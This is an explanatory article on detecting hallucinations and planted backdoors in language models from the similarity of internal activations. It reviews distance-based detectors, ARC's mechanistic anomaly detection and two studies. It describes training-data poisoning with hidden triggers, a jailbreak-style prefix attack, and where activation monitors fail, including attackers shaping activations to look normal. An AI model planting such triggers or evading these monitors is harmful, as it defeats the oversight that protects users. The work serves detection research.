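# Detecting hallucinations and backdoors in language models from the similarity of internal activations

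## Activations, hallucinations and backdoors

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To make each prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations, or hidden states. Some researchers record these activations and test whether they differ when the model hallucinates, meaning it states something false or unsupported as if it were true, or when it has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody planted during training. They collect activations on inputs that the model handles properly, then measure how far a new activation lies from that collection.

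### From a prompt to a vector

Software splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The capital of France is" becomes about five tokens. The model has a learned vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. According to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024), a small model typically has about 50,000 vocabulary entries and 768 numbers per vector. In that design, the model also adds a fixed vector for each token's position in the sequence.

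The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "is" comes to depend on "capital" and "France". A feed-forward step then works on each position by itself. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes a correction and adds it, which Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write in effect as:

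vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared channel that each component reads from and adds its result to. The activation at a given layer and position is the value of the sum at that point. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every vocabulary entry, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). " Paris" should have one of the highest probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the process again.

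Even this tiny prompt, with five tokens passing through twelve layers, produces sixty activations of 768 numbers each. Lombardo and colleagues trained a separate translator for each layer of two 32-billion-parameter models. With these translators, they could already read off the eventual next token at about 20% of positions after the first layer. The models' own final readout, applied to the same vectors, recovered almost nothing until the late layers. Different layers evidently arrange their information differently, so a detector has to compare activations from the same layer.

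It also has to reduce a whole prompt or answer to one vector. The common choice is the activation at the last token, because attention lets that position draw on everything before it. But in generated answers, repetition and drifting continuations often corrupt the final activation, according to *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the last token of the first sentence instead. Another option is to average over all positions, as Ho did in *Measuring Predictability of Persona Evaluations*.

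The choice of which tokens' activations to use seems to matter more for longer answers. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026), the last token, the maximum over all tokens, and a combination of first, last and average gave scores within 0.003 of one another. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), on answers of up to 1,024 tokens, detectors that took the maximum of each learned feature over all tokens beat detectors that used one fixed position by 0.07 to 0.22 AUROC (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect).

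A detector can read the activation at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, or at the end of the answer. Only the activation at the end of the answer can reflect what the model wrote.

### Two ways to fail

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as content that is factually wrong or that the supplied context does not support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and in three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

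Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinated birthdays to the ordinary statistics of training, whereas a backdoor is planted deliberately. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely seen a particular one can only guess. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after pretraining. Evaluations that give no credit for "I don't know" then reward guessing.

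A model can also give a false answer when it has stored the relevant fact. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, collected questions that a model answered correctly on every one of several tries, and then changed the prompt around them. Mistral-7B, for example, correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when the prompt asked for factual and precise answers. Across three models and four styles of prompt, a model gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions it had consistently answered correctly. "Hallucination" therefore covers at least two cases, one where the model lacks the fact and one where it has the fact but fails to use it, and there is no obvious reason why both should affect the activations in the same way.

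An attacker plants a backdoor in a model deliberately. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a model to continue English text in English, except after a trigger phrase, when it switched to German. The attacker doesn't need access to the finished model, only a way to add documents to its training data. In a companion experiment, where the trigger made the model produce gibberish, 250 documents were enough for every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, that was 0.00016% of the training tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved normally, so a tester who didn't happen to type it would see nothing wrong. In the language-switching experiment, even a similar phrase generally left the output in English.

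Unlike backdoors, hallucinations are usually neither planted deliberately nor set off by a trigger. Some phrasings make hallucination more likely, but nobody trained the model to respond to them that way. The two failures also need different checks on the output. A fact-checker can in principle catch a hallucinated birthday, but if a backdoor makes the model answer in German, the answer may contain no false statement.

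Hallucinations and backdoors could be linked by the hypothesis that when a model fails, it enters internal states unlike those of its normal operation. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, adopt a version of this as their working hypothesis, namely that anomalous cases are statistical outliers from the network's normal behaviour. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, write that activation-based detectors commonly rely on the same assumption, and they doubt that it holds against an attacker who deliberately shapes the activations. The hypothesis is somewhat intuitive for backdoors, since the trigger sets off a behaviour that normal inputs never do. It is less clear for hallucinations, because guessing a birthday and remembering one might involve much the same computation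 and differ only in whether the answer happens to be right.

### Failures of the input and failures of the model

Ho also made the stronger claim that similarity between activations can help detect behaviour specific to the model rather than to its inputs. Detecting it requires a way to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart.

Suppose a user asks two models of similar ability, A and B, how to load settings with dotenv-vault-lite, supposedly a package on npm, the public registry of JavaScript code. No such package exists, but both models write confident instructions for it. This is an input-specific failure, because the request is misleading enough that competent models in general tend to fail on it. Now suppose both models receive an English paragraph that ends in an odd string of characters. B continues in English, but A switches to German because an attacker trained it to do so. This is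 a model-specific failure, because it comes from A's weights and does not occur in a comparable model given the same input.

However, the odd string is also unusual for B, so B's activations may move away from their usual range even though B does nothing wrong. The same can happen with any out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike the data in a stated reference set. If the reference set consists of English cooking questions, a Hungarian question about tax is OOD, but a model may still answer it well. A large distance from the usual range can therefore indicate a hallucination, a triggered backdoor or just an unfamiliar input.

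The npm half of the example is real. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 models 270 impossible programming requests, and the one for dotenv-vault-lite fooled 16 of them. Across the whole set, the choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of model explained 15%. Each model answered each request once, so the remaining half or so combines chance with effects specific to particular pairs of model and request. Many model-specific failures would be among those effects.

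Requests designed to deceive will produce shared failures, but *HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic questions, suggests that hallucinations are less widely shared. It tested 17 models on 1,153 candidate questions and kept only the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. Simhi and colleagues also found limited overlap when they took questions that two models both knew and altered the prompts. The sets of questions that each model then got wrong overlapped by only 0.1 to 0.36 (the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either set).

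The definition is a working one, and it leaves a good deal open. One problem is what counts as the same failure. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different wrong titles. All three failed, so the working definition counts the failure as shared, although a comparison of the wording would not. The evidence on wording is mixed:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A short list of options makes such agreement easier.
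- Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, studied invented names of code packages in the programming language Rust. Where the model had mistaken a real module for a package, more than one model produced 55% of the names. For the other invented names the figure was 25%.
- In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which covers newer models, the invented package names of any two models overlapped by 0.219 on average.

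A more serious problem is that models can share a failure for reasons other than the input. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree more in their errors when they share a developer or a base architecture. Two models that learned from the same poisoned documents could share a backdoor, and comparing them would miss it in both. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* could not determine whether shared training data or a shared naming style explained the overlap between the two models with the most invented names in common. How reliably a comparison identifies model-specific failures therefore depends on the choice of the second model.

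Kang and colleagues use an older, similar-looking distinction between uncertainty from ambiguity or noise in the data and uncertainty from a model's lack of knowledge. That distinction divides failures differently from this one. If no model has learned an obscure birthday, each model lacks the knowledge, but the failure is input-specific because comparable models all fail on it.

### Detectors and how to score them

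An anomaly detector is fitted only to inputs on which the model is known to behave normally, which Keenan and colleagues call a trusted set. It scores a new input by how far its activation is from those of the trusted set, and there are several formulas for this distance. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes one such detector, fitted without any examples of the behaviour it was meant to catch. This approach is appealing for detecting backdoors because a defender who does not know the trigger has no examples of the behaviour. But a trusted set provides no information about which departures from normal matter.

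A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples of failures and normal cases. The simplest version, which *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses as its baseline, takes an activation u from one layer and one position, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, and maps the sum to a value p = σ(w · u) between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w until p is high for hallucinated answers and low for sound ones.

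Simhi and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish correct answers, errors from missing knowledge and errors despite knowledge. Accuracy was 60–70% when the prompt already contained wrong answers and about 50% under milder prompts, compared with 33% for guessing. The probes also did better when trained on a model's own errors than on generic false statements. A successful probe shows that the activations carry some information about the failure, but failures may still lie close to normal cases, because a probe can use a small but consistent difference that a distance score would miss.

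Both kinds of detector output a score, and AUROC is the usual measure of how well that score works. Suppose four hallucinated answers score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and six sound answers score 7, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. Matching each hallucinated answer with each sound one gives 24 pairs, and the hallucinated answer has the higher score in 20 of them. The AUROC is therefore 20/24, or 0.83.

Using the scores to detect hallucinations requires a threshold. Flagging every answer that scores 6 or above catches three of the four hallucinations but also flags one of the six sound answers, a false positive rate of 17%. Catching the fourth hallucination requires lowering the threshold to 3, which flags half of the sound answers.

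When failures are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. If 20 answers in 10,000 are failures, a detector that catches all 20 with a false positive rate of 1% also raises about 100 false alarms, so about five in six alarms are false. AUROC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on how rare failures are.

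## What a distance between activations can show in principle

A high AUROC shows that a score tends to rank failures above normal cases, but not why. A distance score could be high because something went wrong inside the model, or only because the input was unusual. Which of these the score reflects depends more on which activations are compared than on the distance formula.

### Three distance scores

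According to *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024), popular detectors of unusual inputs to image classifiers use Mahalanobis distance, cosine similarity or the distance to a nearest neighbour. They all rely on the assumption that unusual inputs lie relatively far from the centres of the training classes.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two activations u and v:

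cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two activations number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the activations point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A detector can store every trusted activation, find the one most similar to a new activation, and use one minus that similarity as the anomaly score.

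Using this score means assuming that only the direction of an activation matters, not its length. The score also depends on where the origin is. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first coordinate. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), changes the similarity to −1. Since only the nearest neighbour counts, an activation gets a normal score if it resembles a single stored example, even a rare one.

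Mahalanobis distance instead compares a new activation with the trusted set as a whole. It uses the mean μ of the trusted activations and their covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together:

d(u) = √[(u − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − μ)]

The inverse of Σ shrinks differences in directions where the trusted activations vary a lot and magnifies differences in directions where they vary little.

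Suppose an activation had only two numbers, x and y, which vary independently. The trusted mean is (0, 0) and the variances are 4 for x and 0.25 for y, so the Mahalanobis distance from the mean is √(x²/4 + y²/0.25). The point (3, 0) then has a distance of √(9/4) = 1.5, and the point (0, 1.5) has a distance of √(2.25/0.25) = 3. In ordinary distance, (3, 0) is twice as far from the mean, but trusted activations often differ from the mean by that much in x and rarely differ by 1.5 in y. If both numbers are normally distributed, about 32% of trusted activations have a Mahalanobis distance above 1.5, and about 1% above 3.

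The formula assumes that the trusted activations form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. Suppose half of them come from English cooking questions and lie around (−5, 0), and the other half come from French legal questions and lie around (5, 0). The mean is (0, 0), so a new activation at (0, 0) gets a score of zero even though no trusted activation is near it. The standard remedy for image classifiers is to use a separate mean for each class of image and take the distance to the nearest one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this version of the formula. Prompts for a language model don't usually come with class labels, so a developer would first have to group them somehow.

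Estimating Σ also takes a lot of data. With 500 trusted activations of 768 numbers each, there are at least 269 directions in which the trusted set does not vary, so Σ has no inverse. Johnston and colleagues had this problem with a related score, and kept only the directions in which their trusted activations varied. This makes the calculation possible but ignores any movement in the other directions, where a behaviour absent from the trusted set might show up.

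Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF* (2000), proposed the local outlier factor, which compares an activation only with its neighbourhood. As *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) sets it out, the calculation runs as follows:

1. For each stored activation v, find the distance to its kth-nearest neighbour. This is v's k-distance.
2. Define the reachability distance from u to v as the ordinary distance between them or v's k-distance, whichever is larger. This keeps tiny distances from distorting the result.
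3. Average the reachability distances from u to its k nearest neighbours, and take the inverse. This is the local density at u.
4. Divide the average local density at those neighbours by the local density at u.

A local outlier factor near 1 means that u lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' regions, while a factor far above 1 means that its neighbours lie in much denser regions. For example, if k = 1 and stored activations lie 0.1 apart in one region and 2 apart in another, a new activation at a distance of 1 from its nearest neighbour has a factor of 10 in the dense region and 1 in the sparse one.

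The local outlier factor works for the cooking and legal questions because it gives a high score to a point halfway between two tight clusters. However, it assumes that the trusted set covers normal behaviour densely enough that normal inputs rarely fall in the gaps. It also relies on ordinary distance across hundreds of dimensions, and there is no general rule for how far above 1 a score must be to indicate an outlier.

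The choice of distance formula may make little difference in practice. When Johnston and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor to language-model activations, the performance of the two detectors correlated at 0.97 across datasets and layers. If the activations of normal and abnormal cases overlap, changing the formula probably won't help much.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

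In the two-number example, a user might ask a question in an unusual dialect and get a correct answer, with the activation at (0, 1.5). Another user might ask an ordinary question and get a false answer, with the activation at (0.4, 0.1).

Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold that gives a fixed false positive rate on the trusted set, such as 5%. In this example that threshold is about 2.45. The dialect question has a distance of 3, so the detector flags it. The false answer has a distance of √(0.04 + 0.04), or about 0.28, so the detector misses it. About 96% of trusted activations lie farther from the mean than the false answer does.

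Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, describe the same mismatch for image classifiers. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

scope of f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the right answer for input x. A safety monitor, they argue, should reject inputs outside the scope, and OOD detection is only a stand-in for that. Replace f with another model and the scope will probably change, but whether an input resembles the training data does not depend on the model at all.

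They illustrate the gap with a classifier that labels small photographs. It was right on 94% of the original test images and 80% of moderately brightened copies. A monitor that rejected all of the brightened copies would therefore discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. It would also accept the 6% of original images that the classifier got wrong.

For a language model, there are four combinations:

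| | No failure | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual activations** | An everyday question, answered correctly | A routine question about somebody's birthday, answered with a fluent guess |
| **Unusual activations** | A question in a rare dialect, answered correctly | A trigger that makes a backdoored model switch from English to German |

A distance detector works if most cases fall in the top left and bottom right cells. The examples are only illustrations, since a backdoor might produce usual activations and a guessed birthday might produce unusual ones.

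A better-engineered score may not help with the top right cell either. Li and colleagues trained a small image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their activations overlapped. In larger networks, even a linear classifier trained on labelled normal and OOD images could not fully separate the harder cases. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as a limit on any distance score that uses those activations, although strictly it is a limit only for linear classifiers.

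Language models learn far more distinctions than a network with three classes, so the dog result may be too pessimistic for them. But a distance score adds up movement in all directions, and most directions may have nothing to do with the failure. This related problem probably gets worse as models get larger. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions most useful for detecting a given set of OOD images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But they needed examples of those images to find the directions, and directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others.

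Mahalanobis distance can detect a failure poorly when the failure shifts activations in only one direction. If trusted activations of 768 numbers follow a normal distribution with a known covariance, their squared Mahalanobis distance averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. If a failure moves the activation by five standard deviations in one direction and changes nothing else, the average squared distance rises only to 793. The distance then separates failures from trusted activations with an AUROC of about 0.67, whereas a score that used only that direction would separate them almost perfectly.

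### Separating the text from the model

Even when a distance score does separate failures from normal cases, the cause may lie entirely in the text. After training, the weights of a model are fixed. The activation at a given layer and position is therefore a function of the text up to that position:

activation = F_w(text)

where w stands for the weights. Within one model w never changes, so any difference between two activations comes from a difference between two texts. If prompts with a trigger score higher than prompts without one, the backdoor may be responsible, or the odd string may simply have moved the activations as it would in any model.

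The weights still matter because they determine how far each text moves the activation. But one model's scores aren't enough to tell how much of that movement would also occur in another model.

Johnston and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with models trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained Bob. The trusted set contained only Alice prompts, so a detector could do well by picking up the absence of "Alice", without picking up anything about how the model reached its answer. They therefore created 16 names for each behaviour, used four of the Alice-like names in the trusted set, and tested on twelve other names of each type. The test questions were also harder than the trusted ones for both types, so novelty alone should not have separated the two types. With the extra names, detection by Mahalanobis distance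 got worse or failed to improve on every dataset except one, which suggests that the original detectors had relied partly on the names.

The generated answer is part of the text too. Suppose a detector reads the activation at the end of the answer, and a backdoored model has just written three sentences in German. The activation will probably lie far from those of English answers because the text is in German, which ordinary language-identification software could also have detected.

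Reading the activation at the end of the prompt avoids this but has another limitation. Kang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty scores for a prompt alone from scores for a prompt together with a particular answer. If a model answers correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, the activation at the end of the prompt is the same both times, so a score for the prompt can at best indicate how likely the model is to fail.

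Three controls would help to isolate the model's part:

- **The same text in a clean model.** This keeps the text fixed and changes the weights. If the detector reads the end of the answer, the clean model has to process the suspect model's answer as well as the prompt.
- **A look-alike trigger that does nothing.** This keeps the weights fixed and the text about equally odd, but leaves the backdoor inactive.
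- **An unusual but harmless input.** This measures how far novelty alone moves the activations.

Here is an invented example of how they work together. Each score is a distance from a model's trusted activations, scaled so that the two models are comparable.

| Text | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraph | 3 | 3 |
| The same paragraph with a look-alike string | 6 | 5.5 |
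| The same paragraph with the trigger | 9 | 6 |
| Harmless paragraph in a rare dialect | 7 | 7 |

In the backdoored model, the trigger raises the score from 3 to 9. A look-alike string raises it to 6, so only three of the six points are specific to the trigger. The clean model also scores the trigger higher than the look-alike (6 against 5.5), so the trigger must be slightly odder as text. Subtracting this difference gives an estimated backdoor effect of (9 − 6) − (6 − 5.5) = 2.5 points.

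The dialect paragraph scores 7, so a threshold of 8 flags the trigger and nothing else in the table. If it had scored 10, the estimate of the model's part would still be 2.5, but any threshold that flagged the trigger would also flag the dialect. A score can therefore respond to something specific to the model and still be useless as an alarm.

Similar controls are possible for hallucinations. A comparable model that answers the question correctly can replace the clean model, and the same question about somebody whose birthday the model has learned can replace the look-alike trigger. If obscure names raise the score in both models, the score probably reflects how rare the name is.

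Most of these controls are available only to researchers testing a detector, not to its users. Somebody who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger, so they can't build a look-alike of it, and they rarely have a copy of the model that differs only in lacking the backdoor. They may have another model to compare, but it will also differ in training and ability. The exception is unusual but harmless inputs, which anyone can collect.

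### Normal outputs for abnormal reasons

In 2022 Paul Christiano proposed a more ambitious goal, which he called mechanistic anomaly detection. The aim is to flag an output if the model produced it for an abnormal reason, even when the output itself looks normal. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes this approach, which he and Mark Xu were pursuing at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true.

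In Christiano's example, cameras point at a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the cameras will show. In the trusted cases, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. In a new case, it may predict an identical picture because a robber is going to replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the cameras. A detector would first need an explanation of the predictions in the trusted cases, in terms of the model's weights and inputs. It would then test whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction in the new case.

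In the general version, f(x) is a number that describes the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Over the trusted set, f varies around an average E[f]. For a new input x*, the aim is to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] the normal reasons can explain. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, this looks for unusual processing rather than unusual inputs, since a model can process a strange input in the usual way or an ordinary input abnormally.

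ARC suggests backdoors as a test case because the experimenter knows that a second mechanism exists and which inputs activate it. The detector also processes the triggered input, which should make the task far easier than finding a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

Another of ARC's test cases is closer to hallucination. A language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may have written this because it lacks the right answer, or because it represents the character as ignorant or as a liar. Only in the first case has the model made a mistake about the fact, but the false sentence can be the same in both, so it is impossible to distinguish them by checking that sentence alone.

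The main obstacle is that ARC did not have an adequate definition of an explanation, but it did sketch how a detector might use explanations. Suppose that three reasons account for the diamond appearing safe in 60%, 39% and 1% of the trusted cases, and that the developer is confident that bad reasons account for at most 2%. Any set of reasons that covers at least 98% of the cases could then be the full set of good ones. Such a set must include the two common reasons but can leave out the rare one. The detector therefore flags any input that only the rare reason explains, whether that reason is camera tampering or something harmless. Even with perfect explanations, this rule can flag a harmless input because the reason behind it is rare.

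Harmless reasons that never occur in the trusted set are a worse problem, as ARC acknowledges. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, then a plan that foils a robbery keeps the diamond on camera for a new reason, and the detector may flag it just as it would flag tampering. ARC's tentative remedy is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a foiled robbery, the diamond's presence explains both readings, but a thief who has taken it must fool each sensor separately. This is a promising way to separate harmless novelty from tampering, but it requires tracing the steps that lead to an output, and a distance score measures only how far an activation has moved.

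Distance can still serve as a rough substitute for an explanation if the abnormal mechanism changes the activations at the layer and position that the detector reads, and changes them more than harmless inputs do. Whether planted behaviours do this has to be tested, and Johnston and colleagues found that it varied a great deal between tasks. This condition must also hold when an attacker trains the model to keep its activations looking normal.

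The trusted set has to contain the full range of normal mechanisms and none of the abnormal ones. Keenan and colleagues point out that this means trusting how the model produced its outputs as well as the outputs themselves. Suppose triggered activations all lie five standard deviations from the mean in one direction. If they make up 5% of the trusted set, they shift the mean and inflate the variance, so the next triggered input scores only about 3.2 standard deviations in that direction. A nearest-neighbour score is even more fragile, because one stored triggered example is enough to make later ones look normal.

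For hallucinations, this condition is hard to meet because a correct answer may be a lucky guess. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest, getting half of the guesses right. If a developer builds the trusted set from the model's correct answers, one in nine will be a guess. The false guesses come from the same mechanism as the lucky ones, so their activations may well be close together. The developer could remove some of the lucky guesses by asking each question several times and keeping only the questions that the model always gets right, but guesses that the model repeats every time would remain.

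## Two studies that treat hallucinations and backdoors alike

A single detector for hallucinations and backdoors needs a signal that both failures produce. Ho proposed activation similarity as that signal but did not test it on either failure. In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a detector and tested it on both. Its accuracy averaged about 83% for hallucinations and 95% for backdoors. However, the way they labelled their test cases makes it hard to tell whether the detector responds to the model or to the text.

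### Predicting answers to personality questions

Ho's study, posted in April 2024, uses recorded answers to predict how a model will answer a question. The questions come from a collection by the AI developer Anthropic. Each asks the model, yes or no, whether it would say a given statement, such as "It's important to be kind to others". Ho used the first 200 questions from each of nine datasets, which cover traits such as agreeableness, appetite for risk, political views and willingness to self-replicate. Nine models answered them, from small Flan-T5 models to GPT-4 Turbo.

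Using one model's answers to predict another's didn't work very well. The best-matched pair, two Flan-T5 models of different sizes, had a correlation of 0.76, and most other pairs did worse.

Looking up the same model's answers to similar questions worked better. For this, Ho used text-embedding-3-large, a separate model from OpenAI that converts a text into a vector. To predict the answer to a new question, Ho found the K stored questions with the highest cosine similarity to it and averaged the model's stored answers, weighted by similarity:

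prediction = (s₁y₁ + … + s_K y_K) / (s₁ + … + s_K)

Here s is the similarity between a stored question and the new one, and y is the log-probability the model gave on the stored question. If two neighbours have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and log-probabilities of −0.1 and −0.5, respectively, the prediction is −0.29.

These predictions correlated highly with the models' actual answers, and near-duplicate questions explain only part of the correlation. When Ho ignored every stored question with a similarity above 0.8, the correlations fell by about 0.20, but the method still beat asking other models in every case except Qwen1.5-14B-Chat.

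Ho then simulated an attack by putting "Hitler mode:" in front of every question. Most models changed their answers substantially on agreeableness, openness, liberal politics and immigration. The average similarity between a question and its nearest unprefixed neighbour fell from about 0.9 to about 0.7 when the prefix was added. Predictions from the unprefixed answers became poor, and for traits such as agreeableness some of them correlated negatively with the models' actual answers.

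The drop in similarity is a useful warning that the stored answers may no longer apply. But it comes from an embedding model that reads only the question, so it would be the same for all nine models. It also doesn't indicate whether a model's behaviour will change. On questions about whether a model would resist changes to its goals, the prefix made little difference to the answers, and the old predictions stayed mostly accurate. The prefix presumably lowered the similarity scores on those questions too, so an alarm based on similarity would have flagged them unnecessarily.

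Ho next replaced the external vectors with each model's own "0-th layer" activations, averaged over all the tokens in the prompt. On ordinary questions the predictions got worse, though they were more uniform across models. Ho suspects that simple averaging caused the decline. On prefixed questions the activations predicted the answers well, but in that test the store included the model's answers to other prefixed questions. Ho reports no comparable test of the external vectors with the same store, so the improvement could come from the store rather than the activations.

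These results are the basis for Ho's claim that activation similarity can help detect model-specific behaviour such as hallucinations and backdoors.

### What layer-0 activations contain

Ho does not define layer 0. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which covers a popular library for running open models, the list of hidden states starts with the output of the embeddings and continues with one entry per layer. Layer 0 therefore most likely means the embedding vectors, before any attention step has combined information from different words. If so, the averaged activation is

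layer-0 average = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

where eᵢ is the learned vector for the token at position i. The order of the words drops out of this formula. "I would lie to help a friend, not to help myself" and "I would lie to help myself, not to help a friend" have the same average, although they describe rather different characters. Some designs also add a position vector to each token, but the average of those depends only on the length of the prompt.

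This is a serious problem for the inference to hallucinations. The layer-0 average for a question about somebody's birthday depends only on the question's words and the embedding table, not on whether the later layers can supply the date. The average might still show that a name is rare, but so could an external embedding model.

The problem is worse for backdoors, because an attacker can plant one by changing only weights in later layers. The backdoored model and the clean original then have identical layer-0 activations on every input, even one containing the trigger, so no distance formula can distinguish the two models at that layer. The trigger may still be detectable as unusual text, but a two-token trigger in a 200-token prompt contributes only 1% of the average.

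The formula also suggests why a store of prefixed questions helped so much. Take two prompts of n tokens each, with averages a and b, and add the same prefix of k tokens to both. The difference between their averages changes from a − b to

n(a − b) / (n + k)

Adding a 4-token prefix to 20-token prompts shrinks every difference to five-sixths of its original size. Among prompts of equal length, a question therefore keeps the same nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, and cosine similarity should pick out mostly the same ones. The prefix barely affects which questions count as similar, but it changes the stored answers. These now come from the model in its hostile persona and are a good guide to how it will answer the next question in that persona.

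This argument is weaker if layer 0 instead means the output of the first full layer, because one attention step has already happened by then. Either way, the study measures only how well predictions correlate with answers, so it gives no detection rate or false positive rate for any kind of failure.

The behaviour that Ho did induce wasn't specific to one model either. With the prefix, the answers of every model except Qwen1.5-7B-Chat tended to agree more with those of other models. Ho attributes this to hostile prompts eliciting similar extreme behaviour from different models. The prefix therefore mostly caused input-specific failures, under the working definition.

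The study does support more modest claims. A model tends to give similar answers to similar questions, so a developer should trust predictions less when a new question has no close neighbour. If a developer has stored examples of a harmful behaviour, searching for their neighbours may find more of it, but a defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no examples to store. Ho also points out that a company could keep the vectors of flagged inputs without keeping the private text.

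Ho leaves open whether later layers would identify inputs that lead to hallucination or deception. Later layers are a more promising place to look. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues studied similar statements in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025). They first searched for the layers at which personas diverge most, and their illustration for a Llama 3 model uses the last layer.

### How AbnorDetector works

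Zhou and colleagues' detector, AbnorDetector, uses activations from throughout the network. They tested it on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion), and Gemma (7 billion). Besides hallucinations and backdoors, it covers jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

The procedure for each type of failure is as follows:

1. Run a set of normal inputs and a set of abnormal inputs through the model, and record the activations at every attention step and every feed-forward step.
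2. At each step, average the normal cases into one vector and the abnormal cases into another, and compute the cosine similarity of the two averages.
3. Rank the steps and keep those with the lowest similarity, for example half of the attention steps and half of the feed-forward steps.
4. Train a small neural network on the activations from those steps to label each input as normal or abnormal.

AbnorDetector-Full gives the classifier the activation values themselves. AbnorDetector-Lite gives it only a count, for each selected step, of how many values exceed a threshold (0.2 for Llama 2), because an abnormal input may activate more or fewer of the model's neurons. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers, so keeping half of the steps leaves the Lite version with 32 counts per input. The Full version keeps thousands of numbers for each selected step.

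Zhou and colleagues use activation similarity only to choose the layers, and it is a rough guide even for that. Suppose the two groups' averages at one layer are the vectors from the earlier example, (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a similarity of 0.98. If no case differs from its group's average by more than 0.1 in either number, the groups are perfectly separable. At another layer the averages are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a similarity of 0, but individual cases vary by 5 in every direction and the groups overlap almost completely. The second layer would still rank higher because its similarity is lower. Zhou and colleagues chose cosine similarity because it is simple, takes little compute and is less sensitive to the size of activations.

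The classifier that makes the decision is a probe trained on labelled failures, so its accuracy doesn't show that failures lie unusually far from a trusted set.

A 2026 revision of the paper includes a direct measure of distance. In the last layer of Llama 2, normal prompts were on average 0.167 from one another and 0.333 from jailbreak prompts. Zhou and colleagues write that abnormal cases were also farther away in most of their other comparisons. The jailbreak result isn't very surprising, because jailbreak prompts can include strange strings of characters and requests for forbidden content, and either could shift any model's activations.

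### Accuracy on each dataset

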